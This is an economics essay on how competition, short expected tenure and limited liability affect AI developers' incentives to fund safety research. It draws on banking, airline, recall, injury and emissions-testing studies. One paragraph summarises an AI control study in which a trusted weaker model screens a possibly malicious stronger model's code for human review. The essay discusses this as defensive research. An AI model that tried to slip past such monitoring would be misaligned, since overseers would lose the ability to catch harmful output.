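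*Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reviews later tests of the inverted U. Griffith also co-wrote the 2005 article. Studies of France, Switzerland, the Netherlands and South Africa support it, but one study found that competition lowered innovation in the United States and another found that it raised innovation in Spain. Competition from Chinese imports increased patenting in Europe but reduced it in America, perhaps because European markets were less competitive to begin with. Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has held up reasonably well, though on average more competition goes with more innovation.

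Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of “Competition and Innovation”*, reanalysed the original data and put the probability that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases above 99 percent. But that result relies on the assumption that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Cincera, Ince and Marques Santos (2025) also found an inverted U in a worldwide sample, with different effects on established firms and new entrants.

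Most of this work measures how hard firms compete but provides little evidence on how often they lose their place. *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, by Garfinkel and Hammoudeh, comes closer by studying drug development. Since 2012 the US drug regulator has given some promising drugs a "breakthrough" status that speeds up their approval, which suddenly leaves rival drugs for the same disease behind. After a drug received this status, rival projects in the middle stage of human trials were more likely to go on to the final stage if few others had been competing to treat the disease, and less likely if many had. Projects that shared a technology with the breakthrough drug were more likely to continue in either case.

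AI development resembles those last projects, because developers use similar methods and are often only months apart. A developer that loses the technical lead is therefore more likely to compete harder than to give up, though not necessarily by doing more safety research.

### Safety research that helps a firm compete

The 1992 model applies to a safety method if the method earns its owner extra profit that rivals can't share. A secret way to make AI agents reliable enough for hospitals might do this. Firms have less reason to develop such a method when they expect to be replaced sooner.

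Some safety research avoids this effect because it helps the firm win the next round of competition. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described it in 2017. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) notes that the technique began as safety work but also made AI systems more helpful to users.

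Tough competition between close rivals gives them more reason to do research like this, and also any other research that would put them ahead. Users seem to care more about having a newer model than about avoiding mild safety faults. If the two kinds of research need the same chips, the escape-competition effect may reduce safety research even as it raises research overall.

Some evidence suggests that competition favours certain kinds of research. Davison (2025), in *More Competition, Better Products*, studied firms that faced more foreign competition after large tariff cuts. These firms patented more new products but, on average, no more new production processes. Product patents increased more in industries where patents protect an advantage well.

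The safety research that AI companies publish shows a similar tilt. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39 percent were about making better use of human feedback and 24 percent were about interpretability. Only 4 percent dealt with AI systems' tendency to seek power, and none with the risks of several AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour techniques that are nearly ready to use, because the returns are quicker and more certain. They add that limiting a system's pursuit of power could make it less useful as an agent.

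The short-horizon argument predicts this pattern, but a company with a secure position might also choose research that makes its products more useful. The counts also leave out unpublished work. Companies may keep research on resisting attacks secret, for instance, because publishing it could help attackers.

### When rivals can use the results

The 1992 model assumes that a discoverer has the market to itself until someone makes a better discovery. A developer that publishes a safety method gives up any such advantage immediately, so it has little of that advantage left to lose through turnover.

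Even without publication, a discovery helps people who didn't pay for it. In the model, every later product builds on it, while the discoverer earns nothing after being replaced. However, the discoverer also takes profits from the previous leader, which benefits the firm but not society. Firms could therefore do either too little research or too much. According to Griffith and Van Reenen, most empirical studies find that the benefits to others are larger than the profits taken from rivals, so firms do too little. The shortfall should be worse for published safety research, which gives away the benefits and takes few customers from anyone.

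Work on AI control has mainly benefited organisations other than the one that did it. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit, published a study of how to use a powerful model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. In one method, a weaker but trusted model checks the stronger model's code and passes the most suspicious pieces to human reviewers. Redwood sells no AI models, so the benefit goes to the developers that adopt such methods and to the public. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on AI control from the three companies in the period they studied.

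Publishing safety research can also help a company's rivals, though the company may have other reasons to publish. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that finds a dangerous capability and can warn others. The warning helps people prepare defences, but it also gives some indication of how far the developer's research has come, so a rival may speed up. In the model, more advanced developers have more to lose from this and withhold warnings more often. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that companies may avoid studying or publicising faults that could hurt sales or bring tighter regulation.

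### Knowledge that outlives the firm's position

A safety method can remain in use after its inventor loses the market. Published papers remain available, and researchers take what they know to their next employer. Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback while at OpenAI, and in 2021 he co-founded Anthropic, which trains its models with related methods. Companies also take over whole teams, as Microsoft did when it hired most of Inflection's staff.

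This protects society's return on safety research, but it can lower the firm's. In a made-up example, a safety method earns the firm that invented it $100 million a year for as long as the firm keeps its position and its secret. The method is also worth $500 million a year to other people while anyone uses it. The knowledge is lost if the firm is displaced before rivals learn the method. If rivals learn it first, the method stays in use forever, but the firm's extra profit ends. The example assumes a discount rate of 10 percent.

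| Displacement hazard (per year) | When rivals learn the method | Value to the firm | Value to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| 0.1 | After two years on average | $143 million | $4.3 billion |
| 0.5 | Never | $167 million | $0.8 billion |
| 0.5 | After two years on average | $91 million | $2.7 billion |

At a hazard of 0.5, the spread of knowledge more than triples the method's value to others but cuts its value to the firm by 45 percent. A leak affects the firm much as displacement does, because either one ends the extra profit.

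Leaks also make the method's value to the firm less sensitive to turnover. If the method stays secret, raising the hazard from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts that value by two thirds. If rivals learn the method after two years on average, the same rise cuts its value by 36 percent, because the firm already expected to lose much of its advantage to leaks.

But the two risks together can stop a firm from doing research that it would do under either risk alone. Suppose the method costs $120 million to develop. The firm would fund it at a hazard of 0.1 even with leaks, and at a hazard of 0.5 if it could keep the method secret, but not at a hazard of 0.5 with leaks. The firm then never produces knowledge that would have outlived it, and other people lose $2.7 billion of benefits.

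When a developer is displaced, its owners recover some of the value of their investment if another company buys the research team, but they get nothing if that company hires the researchers after they have resigned. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt suggest that firms must often do their own research to catch up because a discoverer's practical know-how is difficult to copy. This difficulty protects the discoverer's profit for longer, but it also makes the know-how more likely to be lost if the team breaks up.

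Patents are another way to reward discoverers, since they make an idea public but bar others from using it for a time. A patent on a safety method would keep it out of rivals' products during the years when it might prevent an accident.

### Paying for research together

If rivals will use a safety method anyway, they could share its cost. Suppose a $400 million programme would save each of five developers $30 million a year, starting at once. At a discount rate of 10 percent and a displacement hazard of 0.5, the programme is worth $50 million to each developer. None would pay for it alone, and its combined value to all five, $250 million, is still less than its cost.

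A permanent fund could solve this problem if each newcomer took over the place and payments of the member it displaced. Five developers would then always benefit, and the programme would be worth $1.5 billion to them and their successors. The fund could borrow the $400 million at 10 percent and charge each member $8 million a year in interest, well below the $30 million each saves. Members would pay only while they benefited, so a short expected tenure would no longer be a reason not to contribute.

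A developer could still refuse to join and use the published results for free. Compulsory membership would prevent that, and Trout suggests one way to achieve it. A law requiring AI developers to insure themselves through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, would in effect make them partners in a joint venture for safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also argues for joint safety research, as a way to avoid a race to the bottom.

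In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with philanthropic donors, announced a voluntary fund of just over $10 million for independent safety research. This is far less than the cost of training a leading model, and later entrants have no obligation to contribute.

Joint funding suits research that benefits every developer but gives none of them an advantage, such as tests for dangerous behaviour or studies of how AI systems interact. It is less suited to research like the early work on human feedback, which made models both safer and more capable. Delaney and colleagues note that sharing such work can put a company at a commercial disadvantage, so members might keep their best ideas to themselves. Developers may also offset part of a shared safety gain by moving faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports simulations in which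 competing developers offset between 26 and 34 percent of the gain from more productive safety research.

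## Firms with little to lose: limited liability and the case of banks

A developer whose product causes harm may lose customers and have to pay damages. But a company can't pay more than it owns, and limited liability means its shareholders normally lose only the money they invested.

Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it couldn't fully pay the damages a court might award against it. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as equal to its assets.

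Suppose an AI product has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for all the damage, so it should be willing to spend up to $500 million to remove the risk. A developer worth $5 billion can lose only $5 billion. Its expected loss is $50 million, so it would turn down a $200 million safety measure that the larger firm would buy.

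The smaller firm may also sell products that it shouldn't sell. If this product brought in $200 million, a firm that expected to lose $50 million in liability would gain by launching it, even though the expected damage is ten times that amount. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

### How short tenure shrinks a firm

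Much of a company's value is continuation value, the present value of the profits it expects if it stays in business in its current position. A firm that earns $5 billion a year and discounts at 10 percent is worth $25 billion at a displacement hazard of 0.1 a year, but only $8.3 billion at 0.5. Faster turnover therefore makes a large lawsuit less of a deterrent, just as shrinking the firm would.

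The table applies Shavell's analysis to the $50 billion accident. It assumes that the risk starts at 1 percent and that each $1 million of safety spending removes about a hundredth of the remaining risk. The firm has to pay for any accident, up to the full value of the firm.

| Yearly profit | Displacement hazard | Value of the firm | Safety spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 0.1 | $25 billion | $92 million | 0.4% |
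| $5 billion | 0.5 | $8.3 billion | Nothing | 1% |
| $100 billion | 0.1 | $500 billion | $161 million | 0.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.5 | $167 billion | $161 million | 0.2% |

Spending $161 million on safety is best for society. The larger firm could pay for the accident at either hazard rate, so it spends that much in both cases. The smaller firm couldn't pay, and faster turnover makes it stop spending altogether. So under limited liability, turnover affects safety spending only when the harm would exceed the firm's value, which for the largest developers means a catastrophe.

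The table treats the firm's whole value as future profit. A firm can also lose its cash and buildings in a lawsuit, and a short expected tenure doesn't make them worth less. But owners who expect the business to end soon can pay the cash out as dividends first.

The table assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care, because taking enough care frees it from liability entirely. If courts required $161 million of safety spending in this example, any firm worth more than about $18 billion would comply. A firm worth $8.3 billion would still spend nothing, since it would rather accept a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy. Courts would also have to know how much care is enough, which is hard when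 experts disagree about what makes an AI system safe.

### What a bank loses when it fails

Banks have given economists the best chance to study firms with little to lose. A bank's charter value, also called franchise value, is the value of staying in business with a banking licence. Furlong and Kwan (2006), in *Sources of Bank Charter Value*, describe it as the present value of the extra profits a bank can earn because it faces limited competition, all of which it loses if it fails.

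Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, model a bank that can lend carefully or gamble. If a gamble fails, depositors or their insurer bear the loss and the regulator revokes the bank's licence. The bank lends carefully if the extra profit from one gamble is smaller than the chance of failure multiplied by the value of the bank's future profits.

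Suppose a bank earns $10 million a year from careful lending. Risky loans would raise its expected profit this year by $8 million but have a 20 percent chance of ruining it. At a 10 percent discount rate, its future profits are worth $100 million, so the risky loans would cost it $20 million on average and it lends carefully. If competition cuts the profit from careful lending to $3 million a year, its future profits are worth only $30 million. The risky loans then cost $6 million on average, which is less than the $8 million gain, so the bank makes them.

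Turnover can have the same effect without reducing profit margins. If the bank still earned $10 million a year but had a 20 percent chance each year of losing its business to a rival, its future profits would be worth about $27 million, so it would gamble here too.

Regulators usually respond by making owners put more of their own money, or capital, into the bank. Hellmann and colleagues show why this may not be enough. Suppose the bank that earns $3 million a year must add $30 million of capital. Its owners would lose this money if a gamble failed, which adds $6 million to the average cost of gambling. But capital is expensive, so the rule also lowers future profits. If the new capital costs $1.5 million a year, the average cost of a gamble is $9 million and the bank becomes careful. If it costs $3 million a year, the bank has no future profit left to protect, so the average cost is $6 million,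 the same as before the rule, and the bank still gambles.

Hellmann and colleagues find that higher capital requirements can even make gambling more attractive to banks that care enough about the future. They recommend combining capital rules with a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors, so that banks don't compete away the profits that keep them careful. They acknowledge that American banks under such ceilings competed in other ways, such as by giving customers toasters.

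### What happened when American banks faced more competition

American deposit insurance worked well for decades, but serious problems appeared in the early 1980s. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether growing competition had caused them. The data, described in Keeley's 1988 working paper, cover 85 large bank holding companies (firms that own banks) from 1970 to 1986.

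Keeley measured charter value by dividing the market value of a bank's assets by their book value. According to Furlong and Kwan, the average ratio fell sharply in the 1970s and had recovered only partly by the mid-1980s. Loosening limits on banks' expansion within a state tended to lower the ratio, while loosening limits on expansion between states had no statistically significant effect. Keeley found that banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests depositors considered those banks safer.

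Causation could partly run the other way, since investors may pay less for a bank they know is taking risks. Jiang, Levine and Lin (2017), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, found a better way to isolate the effect of competition. For most of the twentieth century, American states kept out banks from other states. From 1982 they lifted these barriers at different times and for different partner states, until a federal law removed the remaining restrictions.

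Competition increased more for banks that were closer to the new entrants. When California opened its market to banks from Arizona, for example, banks in southern California faced a greater threat than those in the north. Jiang and colleagues could therefore compare banks in the same state and year, which rules out explanations such as a weak state economy. Their sample had 446 bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995.

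They estimated that moving a bank from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to competition raised its risk, measured by how much its share price moved from day to day, by 48 percent and lowered its charter value by 44 percent. These percentages are logarithmic approximations, and the exact changes are nearer 62 and 36 percent. The results also held for small banks and for banks that made no acquisitions.

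Thinner profits leave less room for bad luck, so a bank's share price can become more volatile even if its managers lend as carefully as before. But Jiang and colleagues also found that banks facing more competition earned more of their income outside ordinary lending and lent more often to new customers, whom they knew less well. The 2023 version of the study also reports that these banks lent to riskier firms.

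### The opposite prediction

In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, Boyd and de Nicoló (2005) describe the earlier evidence as mixed and argue that competition can make banks safer. Banks with little competition charge higher interest rates, which make loans harder to repay and give borrowers a reason to take bigger risks. When competition lowers those rates, borrowers default less.

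Temple University's *To Bank or Not to Bank* reports some support for this idea. As states opened their markets in the 1990s, the arrival of out-of-state banks was associated with less risk-taking by borrowers on average. But this does not necessarily make banks safer. *Loan Market Competition and Bank Risk-Taking* shows that a bank may respond by switching to riskier loans, and that this more than offsets the lower risk of its borrowers because competition has also reduced the bank's charter value.

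Another model, in *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, separates how much risk managers take from how safe the bank is. Thinner margins bring banks closer to failure, so managers may choose safer loans to help the bank survive. The banks still fail more often, because the safer loans don't fully offset the lost profit.

Competition can also move business to better banks. Furlong and Kwan cite Jayaratne and Strahan's finding that loan losses fell after states let banks open branches more freely, apparently because efficient banks grew at the expense of inefficient ones. In a 2016 meta-analysis of 598 estimates from 31 studies, Zigraiova and Havranek found little relation on average between bank competition and financial stability.

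Jiang and colleagues' study deserves more weight than a typical estimate in that average because it compares banks in the same state and year. Its results fit well with the charter-value theory that firms with less to lose take more risk. However, it measures the threat of new rivals rather than how long banks expected to last, so it doesn't show how much turnover itself affects risk-taking.

The argument about borrowers has no obvious counterpart in AI. It relies on cheaper loans being easier to repay, but lowering the price of an AI model doesn't make it less likely to cause an accident, and may lead more people to use it.

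### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

Deposit insurance removes a check on banks that AI developers still face. Depositors who know that the government will repay them have little reason to ask how a bank uses their money. *Stealing Deposits*, a study of early twentieth-century American banks, found strong evidence that insurance raised risk because depositors stopped disciplining their banks. Nobody guarantees the money of an AI developer's shareholders, so they have more reason to monitor the firm. But they watch for risks to their own investment, and outsiders whom an AI system might harm can't discipline the developer by withdrawing money.

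Banks also run mostly on borrowed money. A bank that funds $100 of loans with $8 from its owners and $92 from others can pass on most of a large loss. AI developers have relied more on shareholders' money, which makes them less inclined to take risks that could lead to ordinary business losses. But the share of an accident's harm that falls on other people depends on how large the harm is relative to the firm's value. If a developer worth $5 billion causes $50 billion in damage, other people bear 90 percent of it.

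Bad loans eventually show up in a bank's accounts, though Jiang and colleagues note that this typically takes several years. Regulators can estimate future losses from a long record of defaults, but they have no such record for AI catastrophes. A developer can also neglect alignment research for years without any loss appearing in its accounts.

Finally, supervisors inspect banks and can close them. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *FIRREA and Deposit Insurance Reform* (1989) describes how a law passed that year strengthened regulators' power to close insolvent savings institutions promptly. A 1991 law required regulators to step in early at troubled banks. It also let regulators charge riskier banks more for deposit insurance.

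These powers seem to have partly replaced charter value as a restraint on risk. In *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, a draft covering 1986 to 2003, Furlong and Kwan (2005) found that charter value restrained risk strongly at first and more weakly later, after banks had added capital and supervision had changed. American AI developers need no licence to operate, so their caution has to depend more on the fear of losing future profits.

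### Which AI developers could pay for a large accident

Google's parent company and Microsoft each make more than $100 billion in annual profit, enough to pay a $50 billion claim. Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, could probably raise the money by selling shares. But it could do so only while investors still expected large profits, and the accident that led to the claim might lower those expectations. Its ability to pay therefore depends on how long investors expect it to keep its market position.

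Small developers couldn't come close to paying a $50 billion claim. Character.AI's platform sold for just over $32 million at auction, which would cover less than a tenth of a cent per dollar of that claim.

Insurance adds little at this scale. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one person said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million is 0.6 percent of $50 billion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was also considering setting aside some of its roughly $60 billion in investor funds for lawsuits. Anthropic was already using its own resources to help pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Setting money aside makes victims more likely to be paid, but it doesn't increase the firm's assets.

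Econofact explains that insurers lack the reliable data on AI incidents they need to predict losses. A single faulty model could also harm thousands of policyholders at once, whereas most house fires happen separately. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident, which suggests that larger policies won't soon solve the problem.

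Delay makes payment even less likely. Suppose the $50 billion accident, if it happens, comes five years after a developer neglected the research that would have prevented it. If a displaced firm pays nothing, a developer rich enough to pay the damages would value its expected liability today at $184 million with a displacement hazard of 0.1, and at $25 million with a hazard of 0.5. The assumption that a displaced firm pays nothing fits a start-up that closes when it loses its customers, but not a company with other large businesses, such as Google.

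A developer that has closed may also have no insurance for harm that appears later, because many technology liability policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force.

### Making it costly to leave

A government could make developers post a bond, which is money that a third party holds and returns only if no harm appears within a set time. Unlike future profits, a bond keeps its value when a rival displaces the firm. The firm in the earlier example, which earns $5 billion a year and faces a hazard of 0.5, spends nothing on safety. With a $10 billion bond, it would have about $17 billion at stake and would spend about $55 million on safety.

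However, the bond would be expensive. If it earned 4 percent while investors wanted 10, it would cost the firm $600 million a year, more than ten times the extra safety spending. A firm worth $8.3 billion would also struggle to raise $10 billion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such financial requirements may shut out firms that have few assets but ought to be allowed to operate. As with bank capital, an expensive bond also reduces a firm's future profits, and so weakens the incentive to be careful that comes from having those profits to lose.

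Compulsory insurance can deal with short tenure more directly because the firm pays for the risk now. In the same example, an insurer that covered all the damage and could observe the firm's safety work would charge $500 million if the firm spent nothing on safety and $100 million if it spent $161 million. Even a firm that expected to close next year would save money by spending the $161 million. The policy would have to cover accidents that happened after the firm closed.

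If the insurer can't observe safety work, compulsory insurance may do harm. In Shavell's 1986 model, a fully insured firm whose premium doesn't depend on its care takes no care. Insurers could check whether a developer protects its models from theft or tests them before release, but they would find it much harder to judge whether its alignment research will work on future systems. They would also have to offer far more cover than they do now. US nuclear liability law partly avoids that problem by making reactor operators share the cost of a large accident, but it also caps what they pay.

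Successor liability makes a company that takes over a business responsible for harm the business caused earlier. A buyer that expects to inherit lawsuits will pay less for a careless developer, so the sellers bear some of the cost of neglecting safety even if they leave long before an accident.

Buyers can often avoid this responsibility. In the United States, a company that merges with another normally takes on its debts, but a company that buys only the other's assets often doesn't. Bankruptcy courts can approve sales that leave many old claims behind, and Character.AI sold its platform through a bankruptcy sale. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff without buying the company. A rule broad enough to cover such deals might also discourage rescues that would keep good safety teams together. If a developer loses its customers and closes without being bought, there is no successor to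 sue.

Shavell discusses criminal liability and safety regulation, two remedies that don't depend on how much a firm owns. The threat of prison can deter managers who have little money at stake, and they can still be prosecuted after their company closes. Regulators can require a firm to take precautions before it operates, even if it expects to leave the market soon. But regulators must know which precautions work, and neither remedy makes a firm pay for the harm it is still likely to cause when it follows the rules.

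Money collected after a catastrophe that ruined every developer, along with much else, would be of little use. A bond or insurance policy could still help beforehand if the insurer or regulator checked each firm's safety work and charged careless firms more.

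## Evidence from airlines, recalls, inspections and online sellers

Banks are unusual businesses, so evidence from more ordinary industries is useful too. The ideal test of the short-horizon argument would be to tell half of a group of identical firms that they would lose their market in two years whatever they did, then compare what the two halves spent on safety. Nobody has run that experiment. Economists have studied sellers close to leaving the market, firms short of money and firms with many rivals, and each kind of study tests only part of the argument.

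### Sellers about to leave

Buyers on the auction site eBay rate sellers after a purchase. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) compiled the rating histories of a panel of sellers and found that sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average just before leaving the site. Those who planned to leave may have stopped packing goods carefully or answering complaints, as the short-horizon argument predicts.

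But bad ratings may also have driven sellers out. On average, a seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8 percent a week afterwards. Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Exits caused by bad ratings are safety-dependent displacement, or its equivalent for ordinary quality, and they give sellers a reason to be careful. The rating histories don't record what sellers were planning, so it is hard to tell how much each explanation matters.

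A seller's later negative ratings arrived 25 percent faster than the first and hurt sales much less. A seller with a bad record has less reputation to protect and may take less care, as Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn predict for markets where customers learn from failures.

A cleaner test would need sellers who had to leave on dates unrelated to their ratings. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle's study of Chinese farmers at risk of losing their land came closer, but it measured fertiliser use, not safety.

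### Airlines short of money

A firm in financial trouble is more likely to close, so researchers have often used weak finances as a rough proxy for a short expected life. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its accident rate the following year was 7.4 percent lower. At the early 1980s average, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

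Accidents are so rare that this estimate is imprecise. If profits had no connection with safety, a result at least this far from zero would still turn up about 7 percent of the time. Rose used the previous year's profits because a crash could itself reduce an airline's profits. The link became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself in other years, which makes it less likely that the link arose only because some airlines had good managers who delivered both profits and safety.

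The table shows how accidents and reported incidents (hazardous events that caused no serious harm) changed when an airline's operating margin was one percentage point higher. Both columns compare each airline with itself.

| Size of airline | Accidents, 1957–86 | Reported incidents, 1981–86 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.7% | −4.1% |
| Medium | −1.8% | −2.7% |
| Large | −0.7% | +0.7% |

For large airlines, the accident figure may be due to chance. The incident figures are more precise but less trustworthy, because airlines differ in how much they report. If struggling airlines reported a smaller share of their incidents, the true link at small and medium airlines would be stronger than the table shows.

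Rose suggests that regulators may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money. Poor finances might reduce safety because an airline lacks the cash for maintenance, because its owners have little left to lose, or because it cares less about its reputation, and the data can't separate these reasons. Only the last two have much to do with how long the airline expects to last.

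BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* describes a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 percent by which an airline's performance differed from its profit goal, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent. Airlines close to their goal were the most dangerous, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for a target.

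If this explanation is right, the relevant time horizon is the end of the financial year, however long the airline expects to keep flying. If a short expected life were the main cause of accidents, airlines in deep trouble should have been the least safe, and Madsen found the opposite. But an airline whose results are far below those of its recent past isn't necessarily about to close.

Phillips and Sertsios (2013), in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, distinguished airlines in financial distress from those in bankruptcy. Airlines in distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, but service improved once they were in bankruptcy. American law lets a bankrupt airline keep flying while a court holds off its creditors, so it may have more cash to spend, and more reason to win back customers, than an airline struggling to make its next debt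 payments. The study allowed for the possibility that poor service had caused the distress. Its main limitation here is that it measured problems passengers notice quickly, rather than ones they can't see, such as skipped maintenance.

### Debt, recalls and injuries

Studies of other industries also find that indebted firms are less safe. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that firms with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The paper also studied two events that cut cash flow across whole industries, and compared firms by how much debt fell due when the 2007 financial crisis began. Firms had taken on that debt before they knew a crisis was coming, so the comparison is better evidence of cause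 than a simple correlation between debt and recalls.

Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only when a product is faulty and someone decides to withdraw it. A firm that is short of money may put off an expensive recall, which would make its products look safer than they are.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used a much larger sample, with injury records from about 25,000 workplaces belonging to 2,251 American firms between 2002 and 2009. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets, or one standard deviation, injuries per hour worked rose by 5.6 percent the following year. In a firm with 10,000 workers and an average injury rate, that would mean about 23 more injuries a year. Changes in injuries followed changes in debt but did not precede them, so the cost of injuries is unlikely to have pushed firms into debt.

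Cohn and Wardlaw warn that this result alone isn't strong evidence of cause, so they also looked at three events that changed firms' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress briefly let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, which gave some of them a windfall.
- The financial crisis made it hard to replace loans that fell due in 2008, which hurt firms with many such loans.
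- Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to over $130 in 2008, which gave oil companies more cash to spend on their other businesses.

Injuries generally fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at firms with a lot of debt. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow reduces injuries by an estimated 8 to 12 percent. The oil comparison is the weakest of the three because it includes only 19 oil companies. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at firms with more debt, but its sample was small, and firms can cut safety spending in ways that raise injuries without breaking any rule.

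Cohn and Wardlaw think safety is an easy target for cuts because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. The short-horizon argument also depends on those benefits arriving slowly. A firm desperate for cash discounts future benefits heavily, so it should cut the same slow projects as a firm that expects a rival to displace it. Research on cash-poor firms therefore supports the claim that impatient firms cut back on slow safety work, but it doesn't show that faster turnover makes firms impatient.

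Two other studies look at how lenders' power over a firm affects safety. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety got worse after firms broke a condition of a loan, which gives the lender more power over them, and attributes the decline to pressure from lenders to cut costs. *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures* compares China and the United States. It finds that distressed firms had more product failures where lenders could enforce debts strictly, while firms with a lot of debt had fewer failures and tended to invest more where enforcement was weak. So debt may harm safety mainly when owners can lose their company over it, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

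Ownership can also affect how far ahead a firm plans. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that injury rates fell after private-equity firms bought publicly traded companies. They argue that this happened because the companies no longer had to meet short-term profit expectations. Private-equity firms usually plan to resell a company within a few years, but a safer business may have been worth more to the next buyer.

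Profitable companies also cut costs. In 2005, when BP was one of the most profitable companies in the world, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. According to Cohn and Wardlaw, investigators blamed the explosion partly on a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve.

### When speed is worth more

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* that American metal mines became less safe when metal prices rose, although a boom should make firms safer if a shortage of cash makes them less safe. They matched about three decades of mine records with the world prices of 16 metals, which a single mine can do little to influence. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 10 percent, its injuries per full-time worker rose by about 1.5 percent, its violations of safety rules by 1.3 percent, and the violations that inspectors blamed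 on negligence or wilful disregard by 0.5 percent.

In their model, a higher price has three effects on accidents. The mine works faster, which makes accidents more likely. It also spends less time on safety training, because each hour of lost production costs more. But the mine can borrow more cheaply, so it buys better equipment, which makes accidents less likely. In the data, the first two effects appear to be larger.

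Charles and colleagues then isolated the effect of money by looking at companies that own several mines producing different metals. If the price of copper rises, a company that mines both copper and zinc has more cash but no new reason to speed up work at its zinc mine. In cases like this, injuries fell at the mine whose metal had not changed in price, so extra money made mines safer when it came without a reason to speed up.

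The price changes in this study were mostly temporary, so a mine could catch up on training after the boom. It may not be able to do that in a long boom. Charles and colleagues cite work by Hummels and others in which a lasting rise in export demand also led to more injuries and sickness.

The pressure on these mines resembles the race effect because going faster earns more today, however long the owner expects to stay in business. But a mine that sells at a world price has no particular rival to beat.

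### More rivals, and what their customers want

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more competitors passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the pollution from a dirty car mostly harms other people, so competition rewarded stations for being lenient.

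Credit ratings have a similar problem. A company that issues bonds usually chooses and pays the agency that rates them, and it wants a high rating. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency. As Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting which companies would default. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that were changing for other reasons, so the comparison isn't perfect.

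In a third example, carmakers cheated more on emissions when competition was fiercer. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that compared cars' emissions with the strictness of emissions standards and the intensity of competition. Competition was fiercer when a manufacturer had a smaller market share or buyers could choose from more similar cars. Buyers can notice differences in power or price, but not in nitrogen oxide emissions.

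*Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry* (Matsa, 2011) found that supermarkets, by contrast, ran out of products less often when they faced more competition, and that large chains improved when Walmart became a competitor. Shoppers can see empty shelves, dislike them, and can go to another store.

These results are consistent if we consider what paying customers want and can see. Competition raised quality when customers wanted more of it and could leave if they didn't get it, but lowered quality when customers preferred leniency that harmed other people.

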